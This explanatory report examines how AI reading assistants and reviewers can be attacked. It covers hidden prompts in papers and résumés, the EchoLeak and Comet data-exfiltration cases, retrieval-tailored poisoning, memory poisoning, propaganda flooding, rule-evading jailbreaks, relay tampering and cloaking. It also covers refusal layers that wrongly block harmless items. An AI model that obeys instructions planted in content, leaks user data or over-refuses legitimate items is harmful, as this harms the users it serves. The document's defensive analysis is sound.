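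Complete review systems, which may combine several models, also differ in how much hidden instructions change their scores. In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden instructions raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, but the increase was 4.26 points for one AI reviewer and 0.31 for another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several systems on 50 rejected papers and suggests two reasons why some scores changed little. In one system, a second model that never received the hidden text combined the reviews, which may have limited the effect. Another system gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6, so its scores hardly changed whatever the paper contained.

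None of these experiments shows that hidden text got a paper accepted. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a changed score as a changed decision. Human reviewers and committee members still help decide which papers are accepted. Authors may not need hidden text, because changes to presentation alone can raise AI scores, according to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026).

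### How the conferences responded

ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, learned only after choosing its 2025 papers that some submissions might contain hidden instructions. Its *Publication Ethics* now calls submitting such text misconduct if the aim is a favourable AI review. ICML barred its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with AI, but it compares the authors' conduct to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

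Later authors faced penalties for hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. ICLR classified the practice as misconduct for its 2026 conference. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected without review because it contained a hidden instruction. The author had added the text without consulting the co-authors and realised it was a problem only when the rejection arrived.

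In 2026, ICML's organisers used hidden instructions themselves to catch reviewers who broke the conference's rules on AI use. Some reviewers had agreed to use no AI, while others could use it for limited purposes (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). In every submission, the organisers hid an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

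The organisers then searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had promised not to use AI, and checked every match by hand. They found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. They rejected 497 papers because someone reviewing in return for the paper's submission had broken the promise.

These 795 reviews are probably the best evidence of how hidden instructions work in ordinary use. In each case, an assistant followed an instruction from someone other than its user, and the user submitted the result, apparently without noticing. The users were machine-learning reviewers, who should be harder to fool than most people.

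A success rate can't be calculated from the count, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI without being detected. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the hidden instruction was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so careful reviewers could remove it or work around it. Asking for two harmless phrases is also a weaker test than asking for a false verdict, which a model may have learned to refuse.

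In 2026, NeurIPS put hidden instructions in papers under peer review. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed that the authors had added it and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors. A personal assistant that automatically blamed the sender for hidden text could make the same mistake, because someone else may have added it.

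Most differences between a reading assistant and an AI reviewer favour the attacker. A reviewer asks the AI about one paper at a time and is supposed to read it, and other people score the same paper. A reader's assistant may score dozens of messages together, and nobody looks at most of the ones it drops. The user's request also matters. In Lin's own trial, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. A reader who asks only for important messages gives the model much less to weigh against a sender's claims.

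People have also hidden instructions in résumés and court filings that AI tools might read. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) detected hidden instructions in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught. A year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that invisible text in a brief could bias the summary an AI tool gives a judge.

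### Theft and unwanted actions

EchoLeak, the best-known data-theft attack of this kind, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. Researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025 that an outsider could get Copilot to leak private data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said that it had affected no customers.

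Two months later, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a similar finding about Perplexity's Comet. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant went to the user's email and sent information from it to an outsider, according to SlashGear. The assistant could also open other sites where the user was signed in. Perplexity released a fix, but Brave found after publishing that the fix was incomplete.

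A summary request was also enough in an experiment described in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system of several cooperating AI agents on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and planted one malicious email in a large collection of mail. A user then asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. In over 80% of trials, the system ran a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, files that allow their holder to log in to other computers. This was a research system with an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about the mail assistants on sale in late 2026. The experiment does show that an attacker may need only one email, even when many legitimate messages cover the same topic.

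OpenAI advises users to give agents specific tasks, because hidden text can more easily mislead the model when the request is broad, such as to review the mail and do whatever it requires. This advice is hard for the reader to follow, because they hand over 200 items a day to avoid having to say what to do with each. Other protections restrict what the assistant can send out, regardless of the model's output.

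### Getting the text in front of the model

An attack can work only if the assistant processes the attacker's text. Anyone can email the user, and if the message gets past the spam filter and any older sorting rules, the assistant may process it without the user doing anything. TechSpot reported in July 2025 that Gmail's mobile app had begun to summarise messages automatically.

Instructions hidden in a web page can't affect the assistant until it finds the page. The same is true of an old email when the assistant searches a mailbox to answer a question. Many systems search by using a separate model to turn the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The system compares the lists and gives the language model only the closest few documents (five in the tests by Chang and colleagues).

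Most earlier experiments skipped the retrieval step by giving the model the malicious text directly, or by having the user ask about the latest email. Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, one of which held 8.8 million documents. When they planted ordinary malicious text and asked natural questions, the systems never retrieved it, because genuine documents always matched the questions better.

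The researchers overcame this barrier by tailoring the planted text to a particular question, which led the systems to retrieve it nearly 100% of the time. This worked with eight of the models that match text to questions, including commercial ones, and the tailoring could cost as little as 21 cents per question. Existing defences did not reliably keep the text out. The attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask, which is easier for a routine office question than for a private one.

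When the reader asks what the dentist wrote in spring, the assistant searches the mailbox and gives the model only the messages that best match, so an attacker's email may never reach the model. The daily filter lacks this protection because it has to process every new item to decide whether to show it.

### Preferences that stay

In 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned of a growing form of memory poisoning, in which websites plant lasting recommendations for particular companies. Kiplinger's *How AI Chatbots Can Secretly Give Biased Advice* describes how a visitor to one of these sites clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The button's link also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first.

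When the visitor submits the request, the assistant receives the company's text as if the visitor had written it, so even a model that never obeys outside material might follow the company's text. According to Kiplinger, the documents, emails and web pages people give their assistants can contain similar instructions.

One of Microsoft's examples is a news summary that should be objective but uses only one publication. If a web page got the reader's assistant to store a note that one outlet was especially trustworthy, that outlet could keep appearing among the 12 items each morning, long after the reader had forgotten the page. No single fix will end the practice, because the assistant's memory is meant to store preferences. AI companies are adding protections, and users can review the stored memories and delete any they don't recognise.

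*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a version that requires no button. The assistant retrieves a malicious document during a routine web search, and the document alters the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the false memory changes what the assistant does in an unrelated session. There is nothing unusual to notice on either occasion.

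In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send the assistant ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. But none of the standard tests in Chu's survey of 116 papers covers attacks that continue from one session to the next, so the tests can't show how often a planted memory later does harm or how long it lasts.

### Harms that leave no trace

Data theft is harder to notice than an unauthorized email, a false summary or a planted preference. When a hijacked assistant sends an email, a copy usually stays in the Sent folder. If it writes a false summary, the original message is still there to read, and a planted preference stays in the list of memories until someone deletes it. But an employee whose data leaked through EchoLeak might have seen nothing unusual, and the best evidence would probably have been in server logs that employees can't open.

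A dropped item may still be in the mailbox, but the reader would need a reason to look for it. Keuper's hostile note cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptances from 94% to zero, which gives some idea of how easily text can push an item down. However, that note lowered the rating of the paper that contained it, while an attacker would usually want to bury someone else's message. This might be possible if a filter scores many items in the same context, because text in one item can influence how the model treats the others. Keuper's models reviewed each paper separately, so the experiment does not measure that risk.

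The known cases probably underrepresent this kind of harm. Lin found 18 papers because their authors had left the instructions in public files, and ICML found 795 reviews because its organisers knew which phrases to search for. A reader whose assistant has hidden a notice about tomorrow's school closure doesn't know to look for it, and may learn of the closure only on arriving at the school.

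## Can the filter be misled or talked out of its rules without being hijacked?

An assistant that ignored every hidden instruction could still mislead its reader. It judges what is true and important from the text it receives, and other people choose much of that text. Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass, and nearly all the articles the assistant collects are by supporters. An accurate summary of those articles will make the bypass look popular. The assistant is still trying to serve the reader, and the articles need not contain any instructions or false statements.

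### One-sided selection

*Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, May 2026) tested whether the posts a model reads before a decision can change it, keeping the model and the final question the same. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of runs ending in a particular decision from 5% to 100%. Usman also concluded that such a feed could tip a decision the model was unsure about but not overturn one it already favoured.

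The October version, retitled *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, withdraws the conclusion about decisions the model already favoured. Reviewers had pointed out that the experiment lacked runs in which the model read no posts. The opposing feeds had also differed in relevance, style and source, not only in the side they took.

For the new version, a language model wrote 100 posts about remote work, 20 at each of five positions from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Each position had the same mix of calm and heated posts. An agent read 50 of them, five at a time, and then recommended a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement or mostly remote work. There were three selections of 50 posts: a balanced one and two with 10 neutral posts and 40 that were either all pro-office or all pro-remote.

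Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, recommended remote work in all 50 runs with the balanced selection and all 50 with the pro-remote one. With the pro-office selection, it recommended the hybrid arrangement instead in 34 of 50 runs. When Usman only reordered the balanced posts, its recommendations hardly changed. The other model in this test, Google's Gemma 4-e4b, recommended the hybrid arrangement in all 300 runs, whatever it read.

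Usman then tested seven open models on six decisions about remote work, such as where to hire and how much office space to keep. Each answer scored 0 for the office option, 1 for the compromise and 2 for the remote option. A model's susceptibility, Δ, is its average score after pro-office posts minus its average score after pro-remote posts. A Δ of −1 means the model's answers were on average one full step closer to the remote option after pro-remote posts than after pro-office posts. On company policy, Granite 4 had a Δ of −1.00 and LFM2.5 had 0.05. Apertus had −0.85 on two decisions but 0.35 on another, where its answers shifted away from the option the posts favoured.

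Testing every model on long feeds is expensive, so Usman checked whether the effect of five posts could predict the effect of 45 different ones, assuming Δ would be the same. On three model families set aside for this test, the predictions were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.44 when assuming the posts would have no effect. Whenever the short test showed a shift of at least 0.2, the long feed produced one too. But the short test missed 4 of the 13 combinations of model and decision in which the long feed had an effect that large, so a developer can use it to find weak spots but not to rule them out.

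The effect also appeared when models received all 45 posts at once, as they would search results. Usman tried to reduce it by warning the models that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one side. Across the seven models, the warning lowered the average shift by only 0.025, and some models did slightly worse with it. *Sell Me This Stock*, a paper from ICML 2026, suggests that noticing a problem is not enough to correct for it. A check on one frontier model flagged manipulated data at least 99% of the time, but the agent's recommendations became no more suitable for the user.

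The most resistant systems in Usman's study were three versions of GPT-5.6 running in OpenAI's Codex. Forty-five one-sided posts produced no statistically significant shift in any of the 18 combinations of version and decision. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the systems are robust, because the largest shift was 0.40 and, with only 20 runs per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Usman also can't tell whether the resistance came from the models or the software around them. All the posts were artificial arguments about one subject, so the results may not carry over to news or politics.

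Usman tested no people, so we don't know whether a careful person would have resisted the one-sided posts. Changing one's mind after reading evidence is usually reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat selected evidence as representative. A person has more chances to notice the selection, because they also talk to colleagues and remember last month's news. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) compared how defaults, suggestions and highlighted information influenced the choices of models and people. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, misleading nudges swayed the models much more. Nudges change how a choice is presented, not which evidence is available, so this result only indirectly supports the idea that people would resist one-sided posts better than models.

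### False sources and data voids

The best-known case of source poisoning involves Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard, the misinformation-tracking company they wrote the report for, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the network, and 33% of the answers repeated them. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, another 48% identified the stories as disinformation and 18% were inconclusive.

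Academic researchers replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which uses "grooming" to mean flooding the web with falsehoods so that models will learn or retrieve them. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for asking about obscure claims. In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 8% cited a Pravda site and only 5% supported the false claim. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site cast doubt on the claim.

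Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers attributed them to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. They argued that if grooming had worked, Pravda's sites would have turned up for many kinds of questions.

This explains well when the citations appear, but it does not rule out manipulation. Someone who invents an event also creates a data void, because serious newspapers rarely report on things that never happened. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. A false answer can therefore result from deliberate planting and a lack of good sources together.

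Measurements from 2026 show how much the results depend on the questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) describes the largest of them. Software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with its narratives, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

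The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) got much worse results by asking only about data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes answered that there was no evidence of it.

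A study by the think tank Demos falls between these two. It covered 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, and a further 31% used them without mentioning their source.

A reader who asks general questions about the war will probably get a sound answer. The risk is higher with obscure subjects, such as a village planning dispute or a small company's finances, where one planted page might be most of what the assistant can find. A personal assistant handles many such subjects.

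Companies have reasons to exploit this too. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, studied AI agents that rank options for people who are shopping, looking for jobs or planning travel. They planted web pages about an invented hazard, which led some leading models to rate legitimate options lower. This error came from caution on the user's behalf, so training the models to be more cautious might not help. Something similar may already be happening. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) cites a Chinese television report about companies that used fabricated promotional articles to get AI systems to recommend their products.

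One defence is to block known propaganda sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was small, and false claims can also reach an assistant through other sites. For example, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites. A stricter assistant could search only an approved collection, but no such collection can cover every question, as *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out.

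A careful person with a search engine might do no better than a chatbot at spotting propaganda. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. People who open a page can see that they have never heard of the site, but they lose that clue when a summary states the claim as fact.

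### Flooding

Flooding means publishing so many versions of a claim that their number takes the place of evidence. These versions can crowd other sources out of the few documents that a search passes to the model, and the model may also treat each version as separate confirmation.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) summarises research suggesting that models often count copies this way. In one study, paraphrases of a claim changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents. In another, exact copies from a single source swayed models as strongly as agreement among several sources. The paper also reports that when documents conflict, models rely mainly on how closely each one matches the question and largely ignore who published it.

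Telling the model to consider credibility helps only partly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that several families of open models preferred some kinds of sources to others, but that repetition could override those preferences. Telling the models to consider each source's credibility weakened this effect in most cases, but not enough to restore their original preferences.

Suppose 30 of the reader's 200 items are versions of one press release about a phone with a remarkable battery. A filter that treats repetition as a sign of importance will include the story in the 12, and may write in its summary that many outlets agree about the battery. Ordinary software can remove exact copies before the model receives them, but rewritten copies are harder to catch, and language models have made rewriting very easy.

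People tend to believe what they hear often, so the repetition could mislead a human reader too. But someone who read all 30 articles would probably notice that they quoted the same spokesperson and that nobody had tested the phone. A reader who sees only the summary can't notice this unless the assistant traces the articles to their common source.

### Getting blocked items through

A jailbreak targets the assistant's rules rather than its beliefs about the world. For example, if a reader has told the assistant to block gambling, a betting company could disguise an offer as a preview of Saturday's match, with the odds near the end. It could also add text telling the assistant that the rule does not apply to this message. Even if the assistant obeys that text, it may still block every other gambling offer.

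Few studies directly measure how often this works against AI content moderators. Malware scanners are a useful comparison because many software teams have a language model inspect strangers' code before installing it. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains that attackers usually try to make the model declare their code clean, and that a carelessly built scanner will treat their text as an instruction. Cohen gives no success rate, but the peer-review experiments suggest it would vary greatly between models.

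A person sorting mail would rarely accept a claim, written in the letter itself, that the rule didn't apply to it. The disguised offer might fool someone who read only the headline, but anyone who read as far as the odds would recognise it. A capable model that processes the whole text should be able to recognise it too, so a plain disguise is less worrying than text that changes how the model applies the rule.

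### When the reader argues with the rule

The reader who banned gambling offers might later tell the assistant that the ban was only for the winter, or that they need the odds for an article. The assistant normally does what its reader asks, so this kind of rule is probably easier to argue away than a safety rule set by the provider.

People can sometimes bypass even the providers' own rules. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, and Schneier reported that people bypassed them within days. He also argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. The Fable case shows that determined people could bypass the guardrails, but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. Someone who wants to see a gambling offer also has much less to overcome than someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

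It is not clear that the assistant should resist when readers ask it to lift a ban they set themselves. No outsider is taking control, and an assistant that stopped adults from changing their own settings would be annoying. But people often ask for such a ban because they expect to be tempted. Readers may use exactly the same words whether they have changed their minds or are only tempted, so even a better model might not be able to tell the difference. Ordinary software could enforce a one-day wait before lifting the ban, however well the reader argued.

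A friend who had promised to enforce the ban might also give in, but would remember why the reader had asked for it, might notice that the reader sounded upset, and could suggest waiting until morning. The assistant has only its context, which may contain nothing more than the note "no gambling".

### Refusals that hide an item

Safety rules can also keep a legitimate item from the reader. A model may refuse to process text that resembles dangerous material, such as instructions for building weapons. Anyone who can add such text to an item may be able to stop the assistant from reporting the rest of it.

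In June 2026, Cohen's company, JFrog, described malware that used this method against AI scanners. The file began with text that resembled classified documents about weapons. The computer would skip this text when it ran the program, but a language model inspecting the file would process it. The attackers hoped the model would refuse to respond and the scanner would treat the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

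Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every set-up. Gemini analysed the file in its chatbot but refused when Cohen used it through the developer interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model on a local computer all identified the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the models had begun to describe the suspicious code when a separate safety layer replaced the analysis with a refusal, so the refusals did not come from a lack of ability. These results come from one file, and Cohen expects them to change as providers adjust their safety layers.

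For a reading assistant, the harm depends on what the software does after a refusal. If it shows the item anyway, a sender can avoid screening by provoking a refusal. If it drops the item, the reader may miss something important. For example, a stranger's comment quoted at the top of a residents' newsletter might trigger a refusal, and the reader would then miss a notice that the water will be off tomorrow. A newspaper report on chemical weapons or a pharmacist's warning about a dangerous dose might also trigger one, with no attacker involved. Because the safety layer checks all the text in a request together, an assistant that processes messages in batches might lose several harmless ones to a single refusal.

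A careful human reader would not have this problem. They would find the comment strange, carry on reading and learn about the water.

Cohen advises developers to treat a refusal as no result, and to pass the file to another kind of check or to a person. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that the text planted in the malware does not defeat conventional detection methods. For a reading assistant, an even simpler option is to have ordinary software list the sender and subject line of every message the model refused to process.

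## Who else can tamper with what passes between the sources, the assistant and the reader?

Someone who controls part of the route between a source and the reader can change other people's messages, remove them, or copy everything that passes. Different companies may run the site, the assistant's software, the model and the services that connect them.

### Pages that only the assistant receives

A program that requests a web page identifies itself with a short label called a User-Agent string. A site can use this label to send different pages to different visitors, which is called cloaking. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), phishing sites have used cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page and people a malicious one. Other sites have used it to mislead search engines, but anyone who clicked the search result saw the real page and could notice the difference. A reader who receives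 only the assistant's summary has no page to compare it with.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites treat AI agents differently. In October 2026, they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under 15 labels, changing nothing else in the request. Because pages also change between ordinary visits, they fetched each page three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than those among the Chrome copies. The results cover the 4,705 distinct sites that responded to Chrome every time.

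| Label sent | Sites that refused | Sites that sent altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again, as a check | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Most of the altered pages were shorter or different versions that sites send to any program that isn't a browser, which is why the unknown bot received them too. Chen and colleagues checked the remaining text by hand and found only four sites with text that was addressed to AI systems and withheld from browsers. Three served technical documentation with text for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to every visitor with an AI label, but not in the page it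 sent to browsers and Googlebot.

Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that Time magazine had begun making text-only copies of its pages for AI systems and selling advertisements in them, with Ally Bank among the first buyers. The ads are meant to shape what assistants say about brands, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. In August, *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that the search company Perplexity had stopped the ads from influencing its index.

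Refusals are much more common than secret advertising, and they also affect what the reader learns. When Chen and colleagues had six open models answer questions from a refusal notice instead of the page, nearly all the answers changed materially. However, the refusal rates in the table are probably too high for the big companies' assistants, because the researchers sent the labels from their own internet addresses and many sites may have taken them for impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the 180 pages that the imitation had been refused. The test is more likely to have undercounted cloaking, because it would mostly have missed sites that altered pages only for verified AI visitors.

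Chen and colleagues recommend that AI agents sign their requests to prove who they are. That should reduce refusals, but it would also give a dishonest site a more reliable way to recognise assistants. To detect cloaking, they also suggest that the assistant's software fetch the page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy served to AI. This doubles the number of requests, and sites may object to an AI agent that hides what it is.

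A second fetch would not help with text that sites publish openly for AI systems. In the study, 17% of sites had a file called llms.txt, which is meant to guide language models around a site. About 70 of these files contained instructions on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. Answers were 6.9 percentage points more likely to follow such an instruction when it was included. Warning the models that the text was untrusted barely reduced the effect, to 6.7 points.

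### A seller who never sees the reader's data

Advertisers want to influence what people choose, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text written for an assistant could do that. The paper uses "provider" to mean an outside seller who controls only the text about its own product, not the company that runs the assistant.

GPT-5 played the assistant, and six models took turns playing its user. In each case, the assistant could recommend one of three options, and the user decided whether to accept. The seller's text contained general instructions to favour its product, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller knew nothing about the user, and the facts about the products stayed the same. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of cases it was worse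 and more expensive than the alternatives.

The researchers ran 144 cases for each simulated user in three assistant systems. With neutral text, the users chose the seller's product 9.5%, 15.9% and 27.0% of the time. The instructions raised these shares by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points.

Personalizing the pitch made the biggest difference. In the first system, with GPT-5 playing both parts, the user chose the product 43.8% of the time when the text contained only an instruction to promote it. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user's needs raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. In a separate test, a pitch built around the wrong requirements never succeeded, however detailed it was.

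These rates may not apply to people, because models played all the users. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and Wang and colleagues did not test any defences. But the experiment shows how a seller can benefit from private data without obtaining it. The assistant uses what it knows about the reader to improve the seller's pitch, and nothing leaves the system, so a safeguard against exfiltration would not stop this.

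### Add-ons and altered questions

Text passing between the assistant and the model may go through add-ons that the reader has installed. A browser extension may be able to read and change what appears in the browser, and a connector gives the assistant access to a service such as a mailbox. Chu describes malicious connectors that look legitimate to the assistant but hide instructions in their function descriptions, which can lead the assistant to send out private data. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a report by the security company Koi Research on 341 malicious "skills", packages that add abilities to an AI agent. That count doesn't measure how many people installed them.

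An add-on can do harm by changing only the question. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds text to a user's question before it reaches the model, without editing the answer. They took general-knowledge questions from three standard collections, kept those that each model could answer correctly, and altered them in three ways.

The crudest method, adding an instruction to answer wrongly, worked best, producing wrong answers to 55.3% of the questions on average across seven models. Adding a false statement about the subject succeeded 42.9% of the time, and adding an unrelated statement 26.3%. Given the instruction to answer wrongly, GPT-4o-mini did so 85.3% of the time and the larger GPT-4o about 42%. Like Keuper, the researchers suspect that models that follow instructions closely are easier to mislead.

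All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. But the problem may well remain. The added text arrives as part of the user's own request, so training a model to treat emails and web pages as untrusted would not help.

Fastowski and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks from how uncertain the model was about each word of its answer. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, detectors trained for one attack method averaged between 87% and 95%, but a detector for all three scored only 59%. It is safer to install few add-ons and give each access only to what it needs.

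### Relays and the limits of web encryption

A relay is a service that passes requests to several companies' models, often at a lower price than the companies charge. Someone who uses Gmail's summaries doesn't need one, but a homemade assistant might send all 200 of the reader's daily items through a relay.

Ordinary web encryption protects those items only while they travel between two computers. The usual system, Transport Layer Security (TLS), encrypts the connection and lets one computer verify the other's identity. This normally prevents a flatmate who controls the household's internet connection from replacing the weather forecast. The relay decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the model company, and the answer comes back the same way. The relay can therefore read and change everything, even though both connections are secure.

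In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues point out that no model company enforces a cryptographic check to protect text all the way between the user's software and the model. They tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reported that one paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the instructions an agent would carry out. A relay can also rewrite the model's explanation to match the malicious instruction (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026), so reading the explanation does not protect the user.

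Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, later tested 20 relays. They screened 3,332 responses from relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no insertions of such code. This is only mildly reassuring, because the harmless requests gave a thief nothing to steal. A malicious relay can behave well until it receives a particular keyword or a certain number of requests (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*).

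Wu and colleagues did find that seven of the ten cheaper relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A relay might have substituted a weaker model or changed its settings, but no one can tell which from the answers alone. If it substituted a model, published tests of the advertised one would be a poor guide to how well the reader's filter resists attacks. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from passing to failing or the reverse.

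In the first round, four relays returned requests to use tools even though the researchers had switched tools off. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays counted tokens differently or had added long instructions that the user never saw.

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the model company. For people who need a relay, Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS, whose operator can't read the traffic. It handles the text inside an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the program running there. The user's software sends the text only if this fingerprint matches that of code that people have inspected.

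In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary relay and added only about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still see each message's length and timing, and can make a request fail. A filter should report failed requests to its reader, because otherwise the operator could make items disappear without reading them.

### The company that runs the assistant

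Xie and colleagues assume that the model company is honest, so AEGIS offers no protection if that company, or someone inside it, interferes.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish those instructions, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

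An earlier incident is more worrying for someone who relies on a filter. In February 2025, users found from the reasoning Grok displayed that xAI had told it to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval. This kind of tampering is harder to notice than Grok's strange answers in May, because an answer that leaves out certain sources can look normal.

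Advertising gives a provider a commercial reason to interfere. In ChatGPT, ads appear below the answer, where users can recognise them. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reports that the advertiser also appeared in the answer for only 5.4% of 3,697 ads. The figure comes from a marketing agency and isn't compared with answers to the same questions without ads, so it is weak evidence that payment doesn't affect the answers. If a provider did sell places in a reader's 12 items, the reader probably couldn't tell.

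Governments can also demand the data that a provider holds. Gwern argues in *Guardian Angels* (2025) that ordinary cloud services are inadequate in the United States because of the third-party doctrine, under which people lose some constitutional protection for information they share with a company. Gwern writes that the doctrine "destroys all privacy rights". That is an exaggeration, since the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 in a case about phone location records. Gwern also points out that hackers have obtained user data from Apple and Meta by sending forged legal requests, a problem that better privacy law might not solve.

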